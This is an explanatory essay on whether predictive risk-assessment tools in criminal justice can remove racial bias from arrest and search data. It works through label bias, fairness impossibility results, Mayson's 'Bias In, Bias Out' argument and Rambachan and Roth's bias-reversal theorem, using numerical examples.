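# "Bias in, bias out": whether a predictive model can remove the bias in its training data

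## What risk assessments predict and how bias enters their data

A risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to do something harmful, such as commit a crime or miss a court date. American parole boards have used risk assessments since the 1930s, as the legal scholar Sandra Mayson recounts in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). During the 2010s, statistical tools spread quickly through the rest of the criminal justice system. Judges consult them on bail and sometimes on sentences, police departments use them to plan patrols, and other agencies use them to decide how closely to supervise people.

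The models behind these estimates are built from records of earlier arrests, searches and bail decisions. If police officers and judges treated Black and white people differently when they made those records, the difference is in the data. Some researchers think that any model built from such records must reproduce the bias, while others think that a suitable method can sometimes remove it.

### The parts of a risk assessment

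The Public Safety Assessment is a simple tool that American courts use to decide on release before trial. Its developers began with past cases. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), which sets out the formula, gives the number as 1.5 million, from about 300 jurisdictions, but *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* gives it as roughly 750,000. Each case included facts about the defendant, which statisticians call features, and a record of what the defendant did afterwards, called the label. The developers kept the nine features that best predicted the labels, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. The nine do not include race, ethnicity or geography.

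Fitting a model means choosing a weight for each feature so that the predictions come as close as possible to the labels in the past cases. In the Public Safety Assessment, the weights are small whole numbers. For new criminal activity, a defendant can get from 0 to 13 points. Being 22 or younger adds two points, a pending charge adds three and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds one. A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one such conviction and nothing else on file has six points, and a 40-year-old with the same record has four. A conversion table turns the points into a score from 1 to 6.

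A score has no consequences until someone sets a cut-off. Each local court system that adopts the Public Safety Assessment must draw up its own matrix matching scores to conditions of release. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the cut-off for someone weighing costs and benefits. Suppose detaining a person costs society c and preventing a crime is worth b. Detaining someone who would commit a crime with probability r has an average benefit of r × b, which exceeds the cost when r is greater than c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the cut-off is 50%; if it is worth four times the cost, the cut-off is 25%. The data cannot determine which of these values is right. The calculation also assumes that r is the probability of a crime, but most risk assessments estimate something else.

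### Bias in the label, the features and the sample

A court wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime. Nobody has a reliable record of this true outcome, so the usual label is arrest, which serves as a proxy. The official guide to the Public Safety Assessment, APPR's *How the PSA Works*, now makes this explicit by calling the outcome "new criminal arrest", where the foundation's document called it "new criminal activity".

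Arrest is a loose proxy for crime. Mayson cites FBI figures for 2017 in which police cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Missing crimes would matter less if police missed them equally often in every group, because the model would then underestimate everyone's risk by the same factor and the order of the scores would not change. The serious problem is label bias, a systematic gap between the label (here, arrest) and the true outcome that differs between groups or places. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". In the standard example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. A model fitted to marijuana arrests will rate Black people as the riskier group, which is correct as a forecast of arrests but not of marijuana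 use.

Arrests are often among a model's features as well as the outcome it predicts. Suppose two men have each sold drugs twenty times. Police make an arrest for one sale in ten in the first man's neighbourhood and one in twenty in the second's, so the first man has two arrests on file and the second has one. A model that counts past arrests will give the first man a higher score for the same conduct. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in the heavily policed area has probably offended less often, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record.

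Corbett-Davies and Goel think this problem, which they call feature bias, is easier to handle if the label is accurate. The designer can then add each person's race to the features, and the fitted model will give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, for whom they are less predictive. But if the label is itself an arrest, adding features can make the model worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can happen with neighbourhood, even when adding it improves predictions of arrest.

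Bias can also come from the sample, the set of people whose outcomes are known. Police learn whether a person is carrying a weapon only if they search that person, and a court learns whether a defendant will stay out of trouble only if a judge releases the defendant. Computer scientists call such data selective labels. The problem affects testing a model as much as training it, because the test data come from the same decision system that the model is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

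*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It uses 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020, in which about 3.8% of defendants failed to appear in court. Among defendants who were denied bail, the figure was 0.01%, because they were in jail. Taken at face value, the records make the defendants whom judges trusted least look the most likely to appear. The same distortion affects defendants who were granted bail but could not pay it.

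The two researchers tried five ways of dealing with the detained defendants:

- leave their labels as they are;
- count every one of them as a failure to appear;
- drop them from the data;
- drop them, and give more weight to those released defendants who most resemble them;
- give each of them a label based on the 52 most similar released defendants.

Each of these methods is defensible, but each needs an assumption that researchers cannot check against the data. Reweighting, for instance, works only if the data include everything that influenced the judge, including whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom. The choice of method changed the predictions, sometimes by more than the choice of model type did. Even the direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. If a judge releases only the safest members of one group, that group looks unusually safe in the records, and a model trained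 on those records may be too lenient towards the people whom the judge treated most harshly.

### Two worlds with the same data

Label bias can lead a model to predict different risks for groups that reoffend at the same rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Black people and 200 of 1,000 white people with past convictions reoffend. Police arrest half of the Black reoffenders and a quarter of the white ones, and they arrest nobody by mistake. The data then contain 100 rearrests of Black people and 50 of white people, and a model that predicts rearrest accurately will give the first group an average risk of 10% and the second 5%.

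Anyone who knew the arrest rates could correct this by dividing by them. For the Black group, 10% divided by one half is 20%, and for the white group, 5% divided by one quarter is also 20%. The corrected figures are rightly equal, because the two groups reoffend equally often.

But suppose that 200 Black people and 100 white people reoffend, and that police catch half of the reoffenders in each group. The data again contain 100 and 50 rearrests.

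| | People | True reoffenders | Share arrested | Rearrests in the data | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing: Black group | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50% | 100 | 10% |
| Unequal policing: white group | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 25% | 50 | 5% |
| Unequal offending: Black group | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50% | 100 | 10% |
| Unequal offending: white group | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50% | 50 | 5% |

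The last two columns are the same in both worlds, and they are all that a model's designer can see. In each group, the recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the arrest rate. The designer knows only the recorded rate, so a figure of 5% could reflect true reoffending of 10%, 20% or 50%, depending on how many offenders police catch. A larger dataset would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. Testing the model on new cases would not help either, because those cases have the same kind of label and the model would pass in both worlds.

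If the designer guesses wrong, the corrected model misstates white people's risk. Suppose the designer assumes unequal policing and multiplies the white group's figure by four, but the groups actually offend at different rates. The model then puts white people's risk at 20% when it is really 10%. The opposite mistake, assuming equal policing and doubling both figures when police catch white offenders half as often, puts their risk at 10% when it is really 20%.

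Mayson uses the word distortion for a disparity that comes from the data or the predictive process rather than from a difference in the true outcome, and insists that people who argue about risk assessment say which kind of disparity they mean. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the arrest records. For marijuana, evidence about who uses the drug points to distortion. Violent crime is more contested. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report, which would suggest little distortion there. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, answer that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only figures on whom police arrest. Mayson takes no position on violent offences. Much of the wider debate depends on whether arrest disparities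 reflect distortion, so two people who agree on every number in a dataset can still disagree about whether a model trained on it is biased.

### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

Auditors usually compare a risk assessment's scores with the label because they can't observe the true outcome. They can test in several ways whether the assessment treats two groups alike.

A risk score is calibrated if each value corresponds to the same rate of the recorded event in every group. Among people with a score of 60%, for example, police would later rearrest the same share of Black people as of white people. Other measures are based on errors. A false positive is a person for whom the tool predicts an event that does not occur, and the false-positive rate is the share of false positives among all people who do not have the event. A false negative is a person for whom the tool predicts no event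 but one occurs, and the false-negative rate is the share of false negatives among all people who have the event.

A tool usually cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, because the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group to whom the event happens. In the following invented example, a tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%, and a court treats 60% as high risk.

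| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Rearrests among people with the high score | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Rearrests among people with the low score | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False-positive rate | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False-negative rate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated. Yet among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to get the high-risk score. Among people who are rearrested, members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to have been scored low risk.

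No cleverer choice of numbers would avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the quantities together in one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high-risk people who have the event, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, which is 0.40, and for group B it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.10. If the two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

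Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general version, for scores with any number of values. They use average scores instead of error rates. Their definition of fairness requires calibration. In addition, the average score of people who have the event must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

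If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the event. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p. With the base rates from the table, this becomes 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. These equations describe two straight lines that cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. At that point prediction is perfect, because everyone who will have the event has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide and the conditions would not conflict. So all three conditions can hold together only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues add that nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result also applies to probabilities that a human judge assigns.

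A designer can still choose which measure to satisfy. One option is to train the model under a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic, such as the false-positive rate, to be equal across groups. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model that equalises both the false-positive and false-negative rates cannot also have equal positive predictive value (PPV). The choice became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that did well on calibration but badly on error rates.

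All of these measures, however, depend on the label. Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness that use rearrest data may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. In the invented world with unequal offending, the true base rates are 20% and 10%, and the conflict between the measures is real. In the world with unequal policing, both true base rates are 20%, and the conflict exists only in the arrest records. Even a score calibrated to those records is misleading. If police catch half of Black offenders and a quarter of white offenders at every level of risk, a score of 10% corresponds to a 20% chance of reoffending for a Black person and a 40% chance for a white person.

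### Two positions

Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, because every prediction, whether by a model or a judge, projects the past into the future, so an unequal past produces unequal predictions. Removing features, adjusting the outputs or returning to human judgment cannot fix this. The justice system can, however, change which risks it predicts and how it responds to them.

The other position is that a model may inherit, amplify, correct or even reverse bias, depending on how past decisions shaped the data and how the designer builds the model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, for example, report that common models worsen the racial bias in arrest data, and argue that fairness constraints can correct distortions that come from a biased label.

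## Mayson's argument that prediction mirrors the past

Mayson published *Bias In, Bias Out* in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2019, when courts across the United States were deciding whether to adopt risk assessments and civil rights groups were campaigning against them. Mayson, a law professor and former public defender in New Orleans, shared the groups' worry about race but thought their remedies would fail.

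The title adapts a programmers' saying, "garbage in, garbage out", which means that a computer's answers are only as good as its data. Mayson argues that the source of the inequality is "the nature of prediction itself", not the input data, any particular algorithm or even the use of algorithms. On this argument, cleaning the data or getting rid of the algorithm would not cure the inequality, though the title could be read as suggesting that it would.

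### The mirror

Every prediction about crime assumes that, unless somebody intervenes, the future will resemble the past. A forecaster looks at which facts accompanied an event before and expects them to accompany it again. If the records show the event happening more often to Black people than to white people, the forecast will be that this disparity continues. Mayson compares prediction to holding up a mirror to the past.

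The most important choice in designing a risk assessment is the label, the outcome the tool is trained to predict. If police rearrest 40% of one group and 20% of another, the average scores from a calibrated tool must be 40% and 20%. A designer can change who gets high scores, but cannot close the gap between the averages without giving up calibration or choosing another label.

A judge who expects a man with a long record to get into trouble again is also projecting the past forward, but from memory and from fewer cases. Mayson compares the algorithm to a clear mirror and the judge to a cloudy one. Algorithms made it possible to measure an inequality that already existed.

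The arithmetic supports the claim that unequal records of the predicted event produce unequal predictions. Mayson makes the slightly broader claim that a racially unequal past "will necessarily produce racially unequal outputs", but an unjust past does not always leave records that make its victims look dangerous. Selective bail decisions, for instance, can make them look unusually safe.

Mayson points out that people use "bias" in different senses. Some call a risk assessment biased only if it systematically overstates or understates one group's risk compared with another's. Others call it biased if it affects the groups differently in a morally troubling way, even when the estimates are equally accurate for both. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) lists mathematical error in a model, discrepancies in its training data, distortions in human thinking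 and systemic unfairness as meanings of the word. The mirror argument is mainly about unfairness that remains when risk is measured accurately. A statistician who takes "bias" to mean "error" could misread Mayson as saying that every risk assessment gets Black people's risk wrong.

### Distortion and difference in the arrest figures

Mayson calculated national arrest rates for 2017 from FBI arrest totals and Census Bureau population estimates. The Black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except driving under the influence, breaking liquor laws and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times the white rate. Any model that accurately predicts arrests from such data will rate Black people as riskier on average.

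Because most offences never lead to an arrest, the figures do not show whether the gap reflects a real difference in who committed the crimes or a distortion caused by whom the police caught.

Justice Department investigations of the police in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain, which is good evidence of distortion in those places. Evidence also suggests that offending differs between racial groups, though which group offends more depends on the crime. Mayson cites studies in which white and Hispanic college students used illegal drugs more than Black and Asian students did, and figures showing higher rates of gun homicide in Black communities than in white ones, by a margin that varied by state. White men commit a disproportionate share of large financial crimes because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance.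 Mayson attributes such differences to segregation, poverty and opportunity, and rejects the idea that any race has an innate tendency towards crime.

The two problems need different responses. Mayson says designers can sometimes correct distortion and, in theory, can always eliminate it. They might choose a label closer to the true outcome, or collect more data about a group that is underrepresented in the records. One study Mayson cites found COMPAS less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants, possibly because the data included fewer Hispanic defendants. More data might fix that. If nobody can correct the distortion, the court should not make the prediction.

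If groups really offend at different rates, no change to the data or the model will remove that difference from the predictions without making them less accurate. Mayson would instead change the response to risk, by default offering people help rather than detaining them.

Mayson's position is therefore more moderate than the slogan. Mayson accepts that designers can, at least in principle, remove bias that consists of distortion, but doubts that they usually know enough to do so. Mayson also doubts that the three remedies then proposed would remove it. Those were to leave out race and the facts that correlate with it, to adjust the model until its predictions were equal, and to stop using algorithms.

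### Leaving race out of the model

Mayson's argument against colour-blind models comes from experience defending people in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", so three past arrests showed only that a Black man had been living in the city. They hardly ever arrested white men, so a white man with three arrests had probably done something to warrant them. A model that does not use race gives the two men the same score. It therefore overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's and reproduces the past pattern of policing in its predictions.

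Developers have seen the same problem in their own data. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician, and Marie VanNostrand, who designs pretrial checklists, each found that past misdemeanour convictions predicted future serious arrests less well for people of colour than for white people. Developers usually drop such a feature, which makes the tool less accurate. Mayson would rather let the model weigh past arrests differently for each race, which is easier with machine learning than with a short checklist.

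Many designers leave race out of their tools because they believe the law forbids using it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues that the law restricts the use of race less than they assume, and that their tools are less accurate and fair than they could be because of this assumption.

But the New Orleans example works only if the label records the harm the court cares about. In an invented case, 1,000 Black men and 1,000 white men all have three past arrests, and 100 of the Black men and 400 of the white men go on to commit a serious crime. If the label is serious crime, a model without race gives everyone a risk of 25%. Adding race corrects this to 10% for the Black men and 40% for the white men.

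Now suppose that the label is any new arrest, and that police rearrest 500 of the Black men, mostly for trivial things, and 400 of the white men. If the model doesn't use race, everyone's score is 45%. If it does, the Black men's score rises to 50% and the white men's falls to 40%. Adding race makes the model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting serious crime, because the policing that makes a Black man's past arrests a poor guide to his conduct has the same effect on the new arrests the model is trained to predict.

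A racial gap in predictions will remain as long as the label is unequal across racial groups, whether or not race is among the features. Mayson says that removing criminal history might shrink the gap dramatically but would also ruin the model's ability to predict arrest. Some critics would welcome a weaker tool. Mayson replies that if arrest is not worth predicting, courts should stop predicting it rather than predict it badly.

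### Making the predictions equal

Lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate biased AI through its outputs. The most common approach, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* (2025), is to require organisations to test, audit or report on their systems, or to adjust them according to the results. Mayson's objections are to adjustment, and they depend on whether the disparity comes from distorted data or from a difference in offending.

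If a disparity in arrest records comes from distortion, a designer who knew the size of the distortion could adjust the model to cancel it out. Mayson thinks designers hardly ever know this, because the records do not show it. A designer who adjusts the model anyway is making its predictions fit a preferred picture, which may match neither the records nor the facts.

Mayson would change the label instead, for example from any arrest to arrest for a violent crime. Even that may not be enough, because if white communities report domestic violence less often, arrests will understate white offending even where police respond to every report the same way. Mayson concludes that where no label is good enough, nobody should use the data for prediction.

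Xiang (2024), in *Daedalus*, uses the same metaphor but is more hopeful about bending the mirror. Xiang describes AI as an already imperfect mirror that people who work on fairness bend to make its outputs more accurate or fairer.

A rough correction can be better than none. In the earlier example of unequal policing, 20% of each group reoffends, but police catch half of the Black reoffenders and only a quarter of the white ones. If a designer guesses the rate for Black reoffenders correctly but thinks that police catch 40% of white reoffenders, the corrected risks are 20% for the Black group and 12.5% for the white group. The two groups are equally risky, so the white figure is still too low, but the Black group now looks 1.6 times as risky as the white group instead of twice as risky. A designer who leaves the scores alone is still making a guess, which is that police catch both groups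 at the same rate.

Mayson would stop using the scores rather than leave them unadjusted, so the disagreement is about courts that will use predictions anyway. For those courts, it matters whether the designer knows at least the direction of the bias. Under some conditions, a fairness constraint also removes the bias even though nobody has measured it.

If the groups do offend at different rates, Mayson has a more philosophical objection. Equality means treating like cases alike, which requires deciding which cases are alike. Mayson argues that in a risk assessment, two people are alike if they pose the same risk, because the tool exists to measure risk. They should therefore have the same score. Statisticians call this a single-threshold rule.

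Equal false-positive rates depend on comparing Black and white people who turn out not to have offended, whom nobody can identify at the time of the decision. To equalise the rates, a designer might have to classify white defendants as high risk at a 15% chance of rearrest, but Black defendants only at 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance would then be classified as high risk if white but not if Black. Mayson calls this "race-specific risk sorting", and says that anyone who would prefer courts to stop predicting crime should argue for that openly.

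This objection is persuasive only if the tool measures risk fairly. Suppose police again catch half of Black offenders and a quarter of white offenders, at every level of risk, and the score predicts arrest. If a court uses a 20% cut-off for everyone, it will detain Black defendants whose true risk is at least 40%, but white defendants only if their true risk is at least 80%. The court would need different cut-offs for the two groups to treat equal risks alike.

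Mayson's version of the rule refers to risk "calculated with as much precision as possible", and Mayson would reject a label as skewed as this one. The argument for a single threshold therefore applies only after someone has shown that the label is sound. Mayson accepts that it will sometimes be impossible to tell distortion from a difference in offending, and in those cases there is no particular reason to treat a single threshold as the neutral choice.

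### Counting errors and counting burdens

Mayson also objects to equal error rates on practical grounds, because they may leave Black communities worse off. An appendix to the article illustrates this with base rates from Berk's study of juvenile justice data. Police rearrested 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles for a violent crime, compared with 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles. Mayson then supposes that a tool has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 80% in both groups.

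| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrests for violent crime | 140 | 40 |
| Juveniles without such a rearrest | 860 | 960 |
| False positives (10% of those without a rearrest) | 86 | 96 |
| False negatives (80% of those with a rearrest) | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |
| Rearrests that the tool predicts | 28 | 8 |

The error rates are equal, but the tool makes slightly fewer false positives and many more false negatives among the Black juveniles. If an arrest for violence corresponds to a violent crime, and if most violence is between people of the same race, the missed cases mean more victims in Black communities. The tool also predicts 20 more rearrests in the Black group, but Mayson judges that this benefit does not make up for the 70 extra errors.

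The example compares two groups under the same constraint, so it does not show whether the constraint makes things worse for one of them. Determining that would require knowing what errors the same tool makes without the constraint.

The only baseline the table allows is a court that does not use prediction and treats every juvenile as low risk. It would make 140 errors per 1,000 Black juveniles and 40 per 1,000 white juveniles. That gap of 100 is wider than the gap of 70 under the tool, so the constraint cannot be the source of the inequality. The court would also make fewer total errors for both groups without the tool, because it would have no false positives. But counting all errors equally is sensible only if wrongly flagging a teenager is as bad as missing a violent crime.

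Mayson's other version of the example has a similar weakness. It sets the false-positive rate at 40% and the false-negative rate at 10%, which gives 358 errors per 1,000 Black juveniles and 388 per 1,000 white juveniles. If the system contains twice as many Black juveniles as white ones, there are 716 errors among Black juveniles for every 388 among white juveniles. Mayson rightly counts this as a heavier burden on Black communities, but it comes from the number of Black children police brought in, and any tool with a similar error rate would have the same effect.

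Better evidence comes from comparing models with and without a fairness constraint. Mayson cites an estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, in Broward County, Florida, equalising false-positive rates while detaining the same number of people would have raised violent crime by 7%, and 17% of those detained would have been low-risk defendants. These effects are substantial, but the Broward records contain rearrests rather than crimes, so the estimate is reliable only if rearrests are a good measure of crime. In a working draft, Cofone calls the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth, and says the real choice is about which measures to accept and whose interests to put first. At least for models trained on arrest data, a constraint that makes predictions of arrests less accurate could improve predictions of crime.

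Hellman defends a different comparison, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Hellman's view, an unequal ratio is a good reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself. In Mayson's table, the ratio is 96 to 32 for white juveniles, or three false alarms for every missed rearrest, and 86 to 112 for Black juveniles, or about 0.8. A tool can therefore have equal error rates and still look suspicious by Hellman's measure.

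In the same research on juveniles, Berk tested what happens when a designer equalizes this ratio, and Mayson reports the results.

| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of rearrest, ordinary model | 17% | 33% | 16 points |
| Forecasts of rearrest, equal ratios | 10% | 29% | 19 points |
| False-positive rate, ordinary model | 16% | 28% | 12 points |
| False-positive rate, equal ratios | 8% | 22% | 14 points |

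Mayson concludes that equalising one measure widened the gap in two others. Yet the false-positive rate for Black juveniles fell from 28% to 22%, so fewer Black teenagers were wrongly predicted to be rearrested, though a model that predicts fewer rearrests will normally miss more of them too. Whether Black families should prefer the constrained model depends on whether they care more about the gap between them and white families or about how the system affects them.

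The legal scholar Huq (2019) argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that a tool raises a problem of racial equity if it harms a minority group more than it benefits that group. Huq agrees with Mayson that false-positive rates are a poor test, partly because officials cannot know at the time who the false positives are. But Huq also argues that correct predictions do harm, because jailing a father who would have offended still takes him from his children. Huq cites findings that one in four Black children has a parent who goes to jail or prison, and that a parent's imprisonment is associated with a 49% increase in infant mortality in Black families, with no similar increase in white families.

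These wider harms can raise the cut-off. Without them, the cut-off is c/b, where c is the harm of detention and b is the benefit of preventing the crime. If detaining a Black defendant does additional harm s to family and neighbours, the cut-off rises to (c + s)/b. Suppose that c is 1 and s is 0.4. The cut-off then rises from 25% to 35% for a minor crime with b equal to 4, and from 1% to 1.4% for a grave crime with b equal to 100.

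Huq would therefore use the same cut-off for all racial groups in serious cases, where the wider harm is small compared with the crime itself, and a higher cut-off for Black suspects in less serious cases. Huq assumes that most crime is within racial groups, so that a group that bears the harms of detention also receives the benefits. Huq also assumes, for simplicity, that the training data are sound, so the argument does not solve the problem of label bias.

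Mayson argues that Huq's higher cut-off for Black suspects need not conflict with the single-threshold rule, though it looks like a direct breach, because Huq's proposal is about how to distribute coercion and Mayson's is about how to measure risk. A court could give a Black and a white defendant with the same risk the same score, and still require a higher score before detaining the Black defendant for a minor offence. The reply is fair, but it makes the case against equalising outputs much narrower. That case still rules out altering the risk estimate, but it leaves a court free to consider race when deciding what to do.

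An earlier essay by Hellman on indirect discrimination gives another reason to separate the score from the decision. Hellman argued for a general duty not to compound injustice, meaning that a person who acts on the effects of an earlier wrong should not make them worse. Suppose a man's risk of offending is high because the state confined his family to a poor and segregated neighbourhood. Even if the score is accurate and the court treats everyone with that score in the same way, detaining him adds a new harm to the old one. Mayson cites the essay and accepts the point, and so wants the score to be accurate but does not think accuracy alone justifies detaining anyone.

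### Leaving prediction to judges

In August 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations declared that courts should not use risk assessments in pretrial decisions. Mayson replies that judges would still make predictions without these tools. They would try to predict the same events, usually arrests, from the same facts, above all the defendant's criminal record. If police have arrested Black people more readily, a judge who predicts from the record will reproduce that disparity, just as a formula does.

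Judges also add mistakes of their own. They may give too much weight to the current charge or to a case they remember vividly, and they may have prejudices they are unaware of. A 2016 review of the tools American parole and probation agencies use found overwhelming evidence that structured assessments were more accurate than unstructured ones. Researchers can also run a published formula on thousands of cases and count its errors by race, while a judge may be unable to explain a decision even to herself. Mayson fears that campaigns against algorithms will leave the inequality in place and make it harder to see.

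*Developments in the Law* similarly suggests that some of the gaps courts find when they apply antidiscrimination law to AI may always have existed for human decisions.

Mayson does not claim that the evidence for algorithms is conclusive. In one study, people with no training predicted rearrest almost as well as COMPAS did. Officials may also trust a formula too much because it looks scientific. A flawed formula repeats the same error in every court that uses it, whereas a bad judge affects only one courtroom.

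A larger problem with the comparison is that courts rarely choose between a judge and an algorithm. In most of them, a judge sees the score and then decides. Mayson sets implementation aside to concentrate on the scores, but the article cites a study by the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson that shows how much implementation matters. When Kentucky made risk assessment a required part of bail decisions, judges in rural, largely white counties responded to the scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and white defendants gained more from the change. Mayson blames the judges' discretion for the disparity, not the scores. But Kentucky had adopted the two together, and comparing a formula with an unaided judge could not have predicted the result.

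## Police searches in New York: when biased decisions make the model more lenient

Between 2008 and 2013, New York police officers made more than 4 million street stops and over 350,000 searches under a programme called stop, question and frisk. The programme led to a federal lawsuit over racial discrimination and continues on a much smaller scale. Venkat (2025) reports in *NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024* that police recorded 25,386 stops in 2024, and that nearly nine in ten were of Black or Latino people.

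A police department could use such records to train a model that estimates who is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon. Officers may have searched Black people on weaker grounds than white people. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* that, under certain conditions, the more biased the officers were in this way, the lower the risk that the model assigns to Black people. They call this bias reversal. The slogan "bias in, bias out" suggests the opposite, that the model will be harsh on Black people too.

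### The officer's decision

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer decides whether to search each person. X stands for the recorded features, such as age, build, place and time. U stands for signs the officer sees but does not record, such as how the person behaves during the stop. R is race, coded 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not.

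The officer's estimate of the risk is E[Y|X,U,R], the average of Y among people with the same X, U and R. Because Y is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that such a person is carrying contraband. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs c. A biased officer also gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching a Black person. The officer therefore searches when

E[Y|X,U,R] ≥ c − τR.

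If c is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, the officer searches white people whose risk is at least 50% and Black people whose risk is at least 20%. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, though τ can also reflect a difference in costs or a mistaken belief.

The data scientist who later builds the model knows X and R, but knows Y only for the people officers searched, so the labels are selective. The data don't include the signs in U. A model trained on the searches estimates the hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband) for each combination of race and recorded features.

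### Why more bias can lower the estimate

Rambachan and Roth prove in Theorem 1 that as τ rises, the model's risk estimate for Black people with any given set of recorded features falls or stays the same. The estimate for white people does not change.

The proof starts with people of the same race who have the same recorded features. The officer adjusts their average risk up or down for each person according to the signs in U, and searches only those whose adjusted risk reaches the threshold. The model's estimate is therefore the average risk plus the average adjustment among the people searched. A more biased officer has a lower threshold for Black people, and the people this adds have smaller adjustments than those already above the threshold. Adding them can only lower the average, just as lowering the pass mark in an exam lowers the average mark of those who pass. The threshold for white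 people does not depend on τ.

In an invented example, 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people all have the same recorded features. In each group, unrecorded signs put the risk of carrying contraband at 60% for 500 people and at 20% for the other 500. Unbiased officers with a threshold of 50% search only the higher-risk 500 in each group and find contraband on 300 of them. The model is trained on those searches, and its data doesn't include the signs, so it gives everyone a risk of 60%. That is too high for both groups, because the true average in each is 40%.

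Now suppose the officers are biased enough to search every Black person. They find contraband on 300 of the first 500 and on 100 of the other 500, or 400 out of 1,000. The model now estimates the risk as 40% for Black people and 60% for white people. If the department uses the model to search everyone above 50%, it will search all the white people and none of the Black people.

The estimate for Black people is now correct because the officers stopped choosing which of them to search. They still chose which white people to search, so that estimate is still too high. But the better estimate came from 500 extra searches of Black people, 400 of which found nothing.

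A small increase in bias may make no difference. If τ is 0.2, the threshold for Black people is 30%, and the officers search the same people as before. This is why the theorem shows only that the estimate cannot rise.

Rambachan and Roth show that the result also holds when officers make random errors in judging risk, provided that the errors follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve, and are unrelated to the hidden signs and to whether the person has contraband. They do not show that it holds for officers who rely on stereotypes or who judge one race less accurately than the other.

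### The same searches with a different label

Bias reversal depends on what the data scientist trains the model to predict. The data scientist could instead train it to predict the officer's decision to search, or to predict whether officers found contraband on a person, counting everyone they did not search as carrying nothing. The three models give these estimates for the 1,000 Black people in the example.

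| What the model predicts | Unbiased officers | Officers who search every Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 300 of 500 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| A search, among everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Contraband found, among everyone | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The second and third models show bias inheritance, and Rambachan and Roth prove that this result holds generally. Biased officers search more Black people and find more contraband on them in total, even though a smaller share of the searches succeed. The officers' bias therefore affects the label in these two models, whereas in the first it affects only who is in the sample.

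When the officers search every Black person, the first and third models both correctly estimate Black people's risk at 40%. White people's risk is also 40%, but the first model estimates it at 60% and the third at 30%. The third model's estimate is too low because it counts the 500 white people whom nobody searched as innocent, when 100 of them were carrying contraband. Black people therefore appear less risky than white people in the first model and more risky in the third.

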